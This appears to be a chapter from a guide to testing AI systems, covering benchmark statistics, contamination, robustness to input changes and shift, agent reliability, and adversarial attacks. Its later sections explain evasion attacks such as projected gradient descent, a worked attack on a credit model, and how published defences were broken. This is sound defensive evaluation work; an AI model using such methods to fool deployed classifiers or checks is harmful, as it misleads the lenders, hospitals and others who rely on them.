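The rule assumes that the trials are independent. Submitting one application 3,000 times with different surnames would thoroughly test how the model handles surnames but provide very little evidence about other ways it might fail.

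### What changes for language models

Chatbot answers are harder to grade than loan decisions because a correct answer can be phrased in many ways. The simplest grading method is exact matching, which 81.3% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used at least in part. It is cheap and consistent, but it can mark "twelve" wrong when the expected answer is "12". For longer answers, testers use human graders or a second language model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automated grades against human judgements on a representative sample, because AI graders also make mistakes. It also points out that automation can push testers towards measuring whatever is easy to score automatically.

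A language model may also answer the same question differently each time. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces this noise. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly, asking twice cuts the variance of the overall score by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. Further repetition in this example can't cut the variance by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test.

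A bigger problem is that questions often come in clusters, such as several about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error was about three times as large once he accounted for the clusters.

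Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of reusing templates by testing a small maths model on sets of 100 generated questions. When each question came from a different template, the standard deviation of the score from one set to the next was 2.7 percentage points. It rose to 9.2 points when the questions came from only 10 templates, with ten versions of each. The ordinary 95% confidence interval stayed about the same width, so in the second case it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

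The standard correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *m* is the number of questions in each cluster and *ρ* measures how similar the results are within a cluster. Qiu estimated *ρ* at 0.74. With ten questions per template, the interval should be about 2.8 times as wide, and the 100 questions give about as much information as 13 independent ones. After this correction, the intervals for the clustered tests contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. Qiu had to estimate *ρ* from a separate set of questions because a test with only a few clusters contains too little information about how clusters differ.

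Before calculating an interval, testers need to decide which kind of accuracy it should describe. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement of a publication on evaluation statistics, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, or performance on the wider range of similar questions. Intervals for generalised accuracy are wider because they account for the choice of questions. Using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, NIST shows that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. It also demonstrates a method that produces narrower intervals by estimating the difficulty of each question, but this method requires more assumptions. Generalised accuracy is usually the relevant measure for an assurance laboratory, because the client's users will ask their own questions.

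### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on vast amounts of public text, which can include test questions and their answers, a problem called contamination. One way to look for it is to write a new test that closely resembles the old one. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for a popular set of school maths problems. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new questions, while the most advanced models showed little or no drop.

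*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) provides more direct evidence from four public base models, which have had only the first, general stage of training. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question and its reference answer, neither of which was in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typo in one of them.

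When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, that model's average across 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place to last among the four. Two of the others lost less than two points. Marking every leaked question wrong is probably too strict, since a model might have solved some of them without having seen them. But the matching rule misses questions that a model has memorized only loosely, so it may undercount the leaks.

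Contamination extends beyond base models. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the official solution or exact problem details for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

A laboratory can avoid most of this by writing its own questions and keeping them private. If the model runs on the developer's servers, though, the laboratory has to send the questions there. It then needs an agreement that the developer won't keep them, or a new set of questions for the next test.

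### Whether a benchmark measures what it names

A private, well-sampled test can still measure the wrong thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examines 56 benchmarks for this problem. The researchers grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, and ran 53 models on them. They ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated how closely the rankings matched. A correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. If the benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, two reasoning benchmarks should produce similar rankings, and a reasoning benchmark and a bias benchmark should produce less similar ones. The researchers set aside eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because of problems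 with answer formats.

Among the other 48 benchmarks, those for reasoning and knowledge ranked models so similarly that they did not appear to measure separate abilities. By contrast, pairs of safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing, such as bias or the refusal of harmful requests, often had correlations near or below zero. A shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or grading by a language model, predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

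The clearest case is BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there is no way to know. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for new commercial models.

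The safety benchmarks may be well made despite these results. "Bias" may cover several distinct problems, in which case good tests of each could rank models differently. The study also did not adjust for general ability, which could raise a model's scores on every test and make separate skills look like one. Some benchmarks did better. OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, matched other tests of the same fault much better than it matched tests of reasoning or knowledge.

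Desai and colleagues have released their models' answers and scores. A laboratory considering a new benchmark can run some of the same models on it to see which existing benchmarks it resembles.

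## Measuring sensitivity to changes in inputs and surroundings

An accuracy figure measures how well a model performs on cases like those in the test set. Inputs in use can differ from those cases because photographs come out blurred, people mistype their income or hospitals replace their scanners. Variation tests, like those the University of Melbourne runs, cover such accidental changes but not the worst-case changes an attacker would look for.

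### How a variation test works

The tester starts with ordinary cases and picks a change that shouldn't alter the right answer. For images, this could be blur, lower contrast or noise (random specks); for text, typing errors or rewording; and for financial records, rounding. The change mustn't be so strong that a human expert couldn't find the answer either, as when an X-ray is too blurred for a radiologist to read.

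The tester then applies the change at several strengths, including those likely to occur in practice. If someone who earns $4,000 a month rounds their income to the nearest hundred, the figure changes by at most $50, or 1.25%, so changes of about 1% are realistic for the credit model.

At each perturbation strength, the tester records the accuracy and the share of outputs that differ from the originals. When the laboratory changes every stated income by 1%, 60 of the credit model's 2,000 decisions flip, so 97% are stable.

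Accuracy alone might not have revealed these flips. With only two possible answers, each flip either corrects a wrong decision or makes a right one wrong. If the 60 flips were split evenly between the two, accuracy would still be 92%. Depending on the split, it could be anywhere from 89% to 95%.

Counting flips also requires no labels, so the laboratory can run this test on applicants the lender's staff refused, although it can't measure accuracy for them.

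### Cases near the cut-off

The 97% is an average over applicants in very different positions. Suppose the model estimates each applicant's chance of repaying and approves everyone above a cut-off. A 1% change in income won't change the decision for someone far above the cut-off, but it could for someone right beside it. If 150 of the 2,000 applicants are close to the cut-off and all 60 flips occur among them, 40% of that group would get a different decision, while the other 1,850 applicants would see no change.

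Some flips are unavoidable, because any cut-off separates some people who are nearly alike. Reporting stability by distance from the cut-off is more useful than reporting a single average, since the lender could then send the closest cases to a loan officer. Flips far from the cut-off are more worrying, because they suggest that the model reacts erratically to small changes, and a loan officer who reviewed only borderline cases would miss them.

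### Changes that should alter the answer

Other changes should move the answer in a known direction. If an applicant's income rises and nothing else changes, the credit model shouldn't switch from approval to refusal. If it does, the tester has found a fault without needing to know whether that person would have repaid. The laboratory should therefore raise and lower incomes in separate tests and record whether each changed decision switched to approval or to refusal.

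Checking relations between outputs in this way is called metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) traces it to a 1998 proposal by the computer scientists T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu. The tester alters an input in a set way, runs the system on both versions and checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. Testers can generate any number of tests from one such rule, which makes the method attractive when labels are expensive.

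Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 of these rules from 44 papers. Most require the output to stay the same, for example when the tester paraphrases the input. Others require a particular change, such as a more negative rating after the tester adds negative text to a review. The researchers applied 36 of the rules to three language models that are now old, in about 560,000 tests. Failure rates averaged 18% and ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the rule. The worst result came from swapping two names in a one-way relationship, which should have reversed the relationship the model reported.

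When the researchers checked 937 of these failures by hand, only about 62% were real faults. Some paraphrases had changed the meaning, and some pairs of outputs differed but were both acceptable. A laboratory should therefore check a sample of failures by hand before reporting a failure rate.

Metamorphic tests can also miss faults. A credit model that refused everyone would pass the income test because it would never switch from approval to refusal. In their experiments, Cho and colleagues found more faults overall with labelled answers, but the metamorphic tests caught some that the labels had missed.

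### New places, times and equipment

Blurring and rounding alter individual cases, whereas a distribution shift changes the whole population of cases, for example when the system moves to a new hospital or the economy enters a recession. The most direct test is to run the model on labelled cases from the new setting. To look for changes over time, the laboratory could sort the credit model's 2,000 applicants by date and check whether accuracy is lower for the most recent ones.

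The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-documented example. Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital records software, released it in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Researchers usually report its performance as an AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

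Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three outside studies covering 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65. Results at individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

Distribution shift may not explain the whole gap. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, also point to the outcome labels that earlier evaluations used and to the model's use of antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so the model could be partly repeating the doctor's judgement.

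The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, can be tuned to each hospital's past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, better than the first version at every site. But the sites needed different cut-offs for alerts. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to raise an alert at a score of 14 out of 100, and another at 37. If the first site had used the second's cut-off, it would have missed more than 40% of its cases. Even with a suitable cut-off for each site, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis.

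AUROC can also understate the effect of a shift, because it measures only how well a model ranks patients. The review *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* gives an example from a 2019 sepsis-prediction competition. AUROC fell only slightly at a new hospital, but on a measure that rewarded timely warnings, the predictions scored worse than making none.

### Simulating a shift

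Labelled cases from the new setting may not exist yet, so testers often alter existing cases instead, which can be a poor substitute. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, trained models to detect pneumonia on X-rays from one type of scanner and tested them on real X-rays from another. They also tried to predict the change in performance by altering the original images. Among simple alterations such as blur, brightness and contrast, the best produced predictions with a correlation of only 0.30 with the real change.

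Developers often blur and brighten images during training to make models more robust, so a model may handle those alterations and still fail on a new scanner. The researchers had more success with a generative model that redrew each X-ray as if it came from the other scanner while largely preserving the patient's anatomy. The correlation between the estimated and real changes in performance was 0.93 for X-rays and 0.69 for breast scans, where the method underestimated some of the drops.

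These correlations are rough, since the first two rest on 18 comparisons that were not fully independent. The generative model also had to be trained on images from the new scanner, though it didn't need diagnoses for them, so a laboratory with no such images couldn't use it. Stammel and colleagues acknowledge that there is no obvious way to choose the strength of a simple alteration. A weak one may have no measurable effect, and a strong one may produce images that no scanner would.

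### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Some systems include a detector that flags inputs unlike the training data so that a person can handle them. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) recommends such a detector for medical models whose performance falls sharply as patients become less like those in the development data. If performance holds steady, that is encouraging, but the researchers would still want to see the same result at several different outside sites.

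A detector scores how unusual each input is, based for example on its distance from the training examples or on the model's uncertainty. For the credit model, it might flag an applicant whose income is ten times higher than any in the training data. To test a detector, the laboratory mixes familiar and unfamiliar cases and again uses AUROC, here to measure how often an unfamiliar case scores higher than a familiar one.

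Detectors meant to flag unfamiliar inputs can do no better than chance. *CURE-OOD* (2026) tested them on medical scans taken with different settings, such as exposure time and slice thickness. Four standard detectors had average AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The changes in settings generally made the model's survival predictions less accurate, so a useful detector would have flagged these scans.

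A detector can also raise false alarms. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) measured how far tissue images from two new sites differed from the originals. The researchers point out that such a score captures any change in appearance, including differences in staining that may not affect the diagnosis. A laboratory therefore needs to measure the detection of changes separately from the model's accuracy.

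### Rewording a prompt

For a language model, the wording of the prompt (the text a user gives it) is part of the input. Early studies found that trivial changes to the prompt could greatly affect results. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews several of them, including a test of Llama-2-70B-chat, a Meta model from 2023, in which the model's scores with the best and worst prompts differed by 45 percentage points. Another early study, covering 20 models and 39 tasks, found that paraphrasing the prompt could change which model ranked first. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) notes that it was often hard to predict which prompts would do worst.

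Measurements from 2026 are mixed:

- *KairosAgent* (2026) reworded part of the instructions for a forecasting system. Accuracy changed by at most 1.95 percentage points across three subject areas, with no consistent direction.
- *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared 262 prompts with paraphrases, asking four models whom or what to protect in an emergency. There was no statistically reliable change in their choices.
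- *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to invent a creature from another planet, using six versions of the prompt. The average novelty score of one model, Mistral Large 4, ranged from 5.16 to 7.97.

The differences between these studies may come from the tasks as much as the models. An open-ended creative request leaves more room for wording to influence the result. The *AlienBench* prompts also weren't perfectly equivalent, since one said that the creature had "evolved" on its planet, which could steer a model towards biology. In the protection study, by contrast, the researchers discarded a paraphrase if either of two judges rejected it. A laboratory should screen its paraphrases in a similar way, and report the worst result as well as the average.

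The laboratory also needs to know how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same. One of the rules that Cho and colleagues tested left the input unchanged, and it still failed 10% of the time, compared with 17% for paraphrasing and 21% for keyboard mistakes. The rules weren't all tested on the same number of inputs, so the rates are only roughly comparable, but much of the apparent sensitivity to wording could have been randomness.

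If a language model grades the answers, rewording its grading instructions can change the grades, as *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found. So the laboratory should keep those instructions fixed while it varies the prompts under test.

### Repeated attempts

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. A temperature of zero removes this randomness but doesn't guarantee identical answers. Computers round numbers during calculations, and on a shared server the rounding can depend on how many other requests the server is processing. A tiny rounding difference may then change one word, which can change the words that follow.

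Consistency across repeated attempts matters most for agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them take actions such as changing a booking or running code. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Researchers write the chance of succeeding in all *k* attempts as pass^k. People easily confuse it with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, which rises with *k*.

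Attempts at the same task are seldom independent, because some tasks are harder than others. Two agents with the same average accuracy can therefore behave very differently:

| | 90% chance of success on every task | Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, always fails on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Succeeds on all five attempts (pass^5) | 59% | 90% |
| Succeeds at least once in five (pass@5) | 99.999% | 90% |

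The second agent is easier to manage, because its owner can find the tasks it fails on and give them to someone else. Only running each task several times can distinguish the two agents, because multiplying a single accuracy figure by itself would give 59% for both.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turn these ideas into twelve metrics in four groups:

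| Group | What the testers do | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times | Whether the results, actions and costs repeat |
| Robustness | Reword instructions, change data formats and cause tool failures | Accuracy under each change, divided by ordinary accuracy |
| Predictability | Ask the agent how confident it is after each task | Whether its confidence matches its results |
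| Safety | Have a language model check the record of each run | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the harm could be |

The formula for consistency of results on each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Four successes in five runs give a score of 0.36. The final score is the average over all tasks. An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, until outside readers noticed the mistake.

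The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but reliability improved only slightly. Most models handled tool failures and changed data formats well, while sensitivity to rewording varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of approaching a task.

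Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores. Its *taubench airline* page for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 lists an accuracy of 60.3% and a consistency of results of 0.795. For the later GPT-5.5, the tracker lists 79.5% and 0.829 on the same tasks. Accuracy rose by about 19 points, but consistency rose by only 0.034, which could be due to chance because there were only 26 tasks. Consistency also varies with the type of task. The tracker's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives an overall consistency score, which also covers actions and costs, of 0.84 on the airline tasks but only 0.61 on the general ones.

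GPT-5.5 scored a perfect 1.000 for robustness to rewording on the airline tasks, up from 0.872 for GPT-5.2. But the metric compares average accuracy with and without rewording and caps the result at 1, so an agent could fail some tasks after rewording, succeed on others it had previously failed, and still get a perfect score. As with the credit model's flipped decisions, the laboratory has to compare results case by case to detect such changes.

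The consistency an agent needs depends on whether a person reviews its output. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with 90% accuracy and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant with such review, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

### Reporting stress results separately

Averaging ordinary and stress results into one figure hides the difference between them. If the credit model is 92% accurate on ordinary applications and 80% accurate on applications full of typing errors, the average is 86%, which describes neither situation. The average also depends on which stress tests the laboratory ran, and adding a few easy ones would raise it.

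A combined figure makes sense only if the laboratory knows how common each condition is. If 2% of real applications were full of typing errors, overall accuracy would be 0.98 × 92% + 0.02 × 80%, or about 91.8%. That is a fair estimate of everyday performance, but it almost completely hides the lower accuracy for the 2%. For rare events such as a recession or a new scanner, the laboratory may have no sensible frequency to use.

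Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends reporting sensitivity to changes, variation between runs and worst-case results alongside average accuracy. For each stress test, the laboratory should also state the type and strength of the change, because "80% accurate under stress" means little without them. For the credit model, the laboratory would report that a 1% change in stated income flipped 60 of 2,000 decisions. The laboratory and the lender did not agree on a pass mark for stability, so the report should present this result as a finding, not as a pass.

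## Testing resistance to deliberate attack

A model can handle thousands of random typing errors and still fail on one entry that an attacker has carefully chosen. To test for this, the laboratory has to attack the model, and the result depends heavily on what the laboratory assumes an attacker can do.

### Threat models

The laboratory starts by writing a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. NIST's official taxonomy of attacks, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, has a similar structure. According to the OECD (2026), it covers the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, as well as the stage of the system's life at which the attack takes place. In an evasion attack, someone alters the inputs to a finished model. In a poisoning attack, someone alters the data from which the model learns. (Attacks that extract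 private data need tests of their own.)

The credit model could face at least three attackers:

| Attacker | Wants | Knows | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | One loan | The form and the lender's decision | Their own stated income and job |
| Broker | Loans for many clients | Which past applications succeeded | Stated income and job on many applications |
| Data supplier | Approval for accomplices later on | Which records the lender trains on | Some of the training records |

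The same model can score very differently against different attackers. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier of small photographs to resist attack. Its accuracy was 46% against attackers who could see its parameters, and 64% against attackers who could not and had to use another model to work out how to alter the photographs. Either figure is nearly meaningless unless the report also states the threat model.

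### Evasion as a search

An evasion test is a search. Among all the permitted changes to an input, the tester looks for the one that makes the model most wrong. Mądry and colleagues write this as

max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*)

Here *x* is the original input, *y* is the right answer, θ stands for the model's parameters, δ is the change, and *S* is the set of changes that the threat model permits. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. For photographs, testers often define *S* as the changes that move no colour value by more than 8 on its scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice.

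There are far too many permitted changes to try them all, so testers need a shortcut. The standard one is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the permitted range around the original input.
2. Calculate the gradient, which shows for each number in the input whether raising it slightly would increase or decrease the loss.
3. Move every number a small step in the direction that increases the loss.
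4. If any number has left the permitted range, move it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often dozens or hundreds of times, then start again from other random points and keep the worst result.

A colour value that starts at 100 might rise by 2 at a time until it reaches 108, where step 4 would hold it. Despite the word "descent", the attacker is trying to increase the loss.

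A tester needs white-box access to calculate a gradient directly. With black-box access, the tester can sometimes estimate the gradient by submitting slightly different inputs and comparing the scores, or can search for a successful attack by trial and error.

### Accuracy under attack

Accuracy under attack is the share of test cases that the model still gets right after the tester has searched for a harmful change to each one. Finding a change that fools the model proves that it is vulnerable on that case, but a search that finds none may have been too weak. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the model's true robustness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack can work, while an attacker needs only one that does.

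There is some evidence that PGD is a strong search when the gradients are informative. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were closely bunched, with no outliers. They inferred that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better, but acknowledged that there could be a few isolated points with much higher loss that such a search would miss.

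### The credit model under attack

Suppose applicants can alter two self-reported fields, their income and their job. The laboratory can try every job on the form's list with a range of incomes up to a believable maximum, so it doesn't need gradients. It does this for the 715 applicants whom the model correctly refused, because approving them would cost the lender money. For 620 of them, it finds a combination that gets the loan approved.

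Under attack, correct decisions fall from 1,840 to 1,220 out of 2,000. That is 61% accuracy, slightly worse than the 62% from approving everyone. By the lender's figures, a good loan earns $1,000 and a bad one loses $5,000, so the attack turns a $900,000 profit on these applicants into a $2.2 million loss.

Because the search was close to exhaustive, 61% is nearly exact for this threat model, but it depends on who the laboratory assumes will lie. If the 115 creditworthy applicants the model refused also lied and won approval, accuracy would rise to about 67%, because approving them is the right decision.

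### Is that threat realistic?

Accuracy falls to 61% only if every would-be defaulter lies and finds the combination that works. Real applicants can't see the model and may get only one or two attempts. Many people who default expected to repay when they applied and had no intention of cheating. If only one in ten of the 620 succeeded, accuracy would be 88.9%, which is still below the 90% pass mark for ordinary accuracy. Just 41 successful lies would bring accuracy below that mark.

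A broker is a more serious threat than a single applicant, because a broker who sees hundreds of decisions can learn which jobs and incomes get approved. If the lender checks income by asking for payslips, the laboratory should run the test again with only the job free to change.

Results on real lending data were less severe. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) attacked models trained on nearly 400,000 loans from Lending Club, an American lending platform. They changed only fields they judged an applicant could plausibly manipulate, such as income, debt relative to income, and loan purpose. The table shows the results for their simplest model, a logistic regression.

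| Test | Accuracy | Share of defaulters the model caught |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.3% | 75.8% |
| PGD | 80.1% | 65.0% |
| DeepFool, which seeks the smallest change that flips a decision | 78.4% | 56.2% |

Accuracy barely changed because most borrowers repaid and the attacks did not alter those cases. But the share of defaulters caught fell by up to 20 percentage points.

Niewzwaag and colleagues call their attacks stylised because the attacks leave out the lender's checks and most of what drives real fraud. PGD could also move each field by up to a tenth of its range in the data. That may be a lot of money for incomes, because a few very high earners widen the range. A lender could check some of the fields, such as the balance on a credit card, with a credit bureau.

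Researchers who study software that detects intruders in computer networks have similar doubts about gradient attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of a real intruder ever using gradients to avoid detection. Simple changes that require no knowledge of the model are more practical. The laboratory should therefore also test the credit model against an obvious lie, for instance by raising everyone's stated income by 20%. It should report that result beside the 61%, which describes a very well-informed attacker.

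### Defences that failed when the attack changed

Developers have proposed many ways to make models resist evasion, but most have failed under further testing. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradient useless to a search like PGD, for example by adding randomness or a processing step with no usable slope. The harmful inputs still existed, and the researchers defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly, using attacks designed to get round the obstacle.

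They also list five signs that a test has failed to search properly:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- Attacks with no limit on the size of the change still fail on some inputs.
- Random guessing finds harmful inputs where the gradient search finds none.
- Allowing larger changes does not make the attack more successful.

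A laboratory can check for all five with little effort, but a clean result doesn't prove that the test was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that other researchers had begun to treat the list as conclusive, although it misses some cases.

In the Lending Club study, Niewzwaag and colleagues also retrained their models with attacked examples in the training data, a defence called adversarial training. One of the retrained models scored 84.6% on ordinary applications and 89.8% on attacked ones. The higher score under attack shows that the attack was not thorough, because a thorough attack would leave an application unchanged when no change lowered the model's accuracy. The researchers attribute the result to the attack shifting the fields by a fixed amount, which the model learned to recognise. An attacker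 who knew this could use smaller changes, so the 89.8% is little evidence of how the model would perform against such an attacker.

By 2020 most developers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defence, but this did not help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen published defences they examined, although nearly all had already been through some adaptive testing.

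One defence changed a network so that each layer kept only its largest values and set the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input then made the output change abruptly, and the gradient at any single point was uninformative. The developers claimed 50.0% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near each image, which smoothed out these abrupt changes, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Another defence was so random that it misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could beat it by submitting the same image until it made a mistake.

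The successful attacks were mostly simpler than the ones the developers had tried, and used well-known tools. The developers had not looked closely at how their own defences might fail. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive testing, because each defence needs its own attack, but this may be changing. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can break published image defences unaided, a task it describes as hard but not intractable for the models of the time.

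### How much the attack software matters

A well-chosen attack can still give a misleading result if the attack software is poor. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) identifies three recurring flaws in the tests behind claims of robustness. Researchers test attacks on different models and measure success in different ways. Programmers rewrite attacks for public software libraries without checking them against the original code. Some attacks get far more computing time than others.

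The evidence comes from *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by an overlapping team that compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine image classifiers. Each attack could run the model forwards or backwards at most 2,000 times per image. For each image, the researchers recorded the smallest change each attack found that fooled the model, and used the smallest of these as the yardstick. An attack that matched the yardstick on every image would score 100%. An even smaller change could fool the model, since the yardstick is only the best result from the attacks they tried.

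The same attack could score very differently depending on where the code came from. APGD, a refinement of PGD, scored 90.9% on a set of small photographs with its inventors' code and 26% with the version in the popular library ART. The main difference was that ART restarted the search five times by default, while the original ran it once, so ART used up its allowance before trying smaller changes. The gap might well shrink with a larger allowance, but a tester who accepted the defaults wouldn't know the gap existed.

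The inventors' own code can also perform worse than another version of the same attack. On a set of larger photographs, the AdvLib library's version of APGD scored 97% and the original code scored 39.1%, apparently because they used different loss functions. The researchers also found programming errors that made some attacks crash.

A weak attack makes the model look strong, so these differences flatter the client. No single attack scored 100%, and Cinà, Rony and colleagues suggest combining several. In practice, a laboratory should:

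- run several highly ranked attacks and count a case as correct only if the model survives all of them;
- try the attack software first on an undefended model, whose accuracy should fall to about zero;
- increase the number of steps until accuracy stops falling;
- plot accuracy against the size of the permitted change, because a single size can hide a sudden collapse just beyond it;
- record the library, version, settings and computing allowance in the report.

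AttackBench covers only image classifiers. *TabularBench* (2024) covers data in tables, such as loan applications. It combines gradients with other kinds of search and accounts for the constraints on real records. Without these constraints, an attack might succeed by changing a loan application to show more years of employment than the applicant's age.

### Certified robustness

Certification proves that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer, which avoids the contest between attacks and defences. The proof gives a lower bound on robustness, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. If a laboratory certifies 49% of a classifier's answers as both correct and stable, and its best attack leaves 60% correct, true accuracy against that kind of change lies between 49% and 60%.

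Randomised smoothing is the best-known method for large models. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make many copies of an input, add random noise to each and ask the original classifier about all of them. The smoothed classifier's answer is whichever category wins the most votes. If there are two categories and the winner's probability is *p*, no change smaller than the radius *R* can alter the result:

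*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For a probability of 0.99, Φ⁻¹ is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

An attacker who changes the input also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, but if the change is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and colleagues prove that, even for the classifier that would lose votes fastest, a change of size *d* leaves the winner with a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ). In the example, a change of size 1 would leave the winner with at least 63% of the vote. At 1.16, the guarantee drops to 50%, and the other category could win.

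Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network, so the tester estimates it from a sample and uses the lower end of the confidence interval. By the rule of three, if 300 noisy copies all produce the same answer, the tester can be 95% confident that *p* is at least 0.99. A laboratory that certifies thousands of inputs would want much higher confidence for each one, which requires many more copies.

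Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the answer is correct and provably stable.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The radius measures the total size of a change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to alter 1,000 values by 8 levels each. But altering every value in a 224-by-224 colour image by 8 levels, which a person would hardly notice, is a change of about 12, four times the largest radius in the table. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) also notes that certified radii are usually smaller than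 changes people can't see, and concludes that no current defence is satisfactory on scale, proof and practical robustness together.

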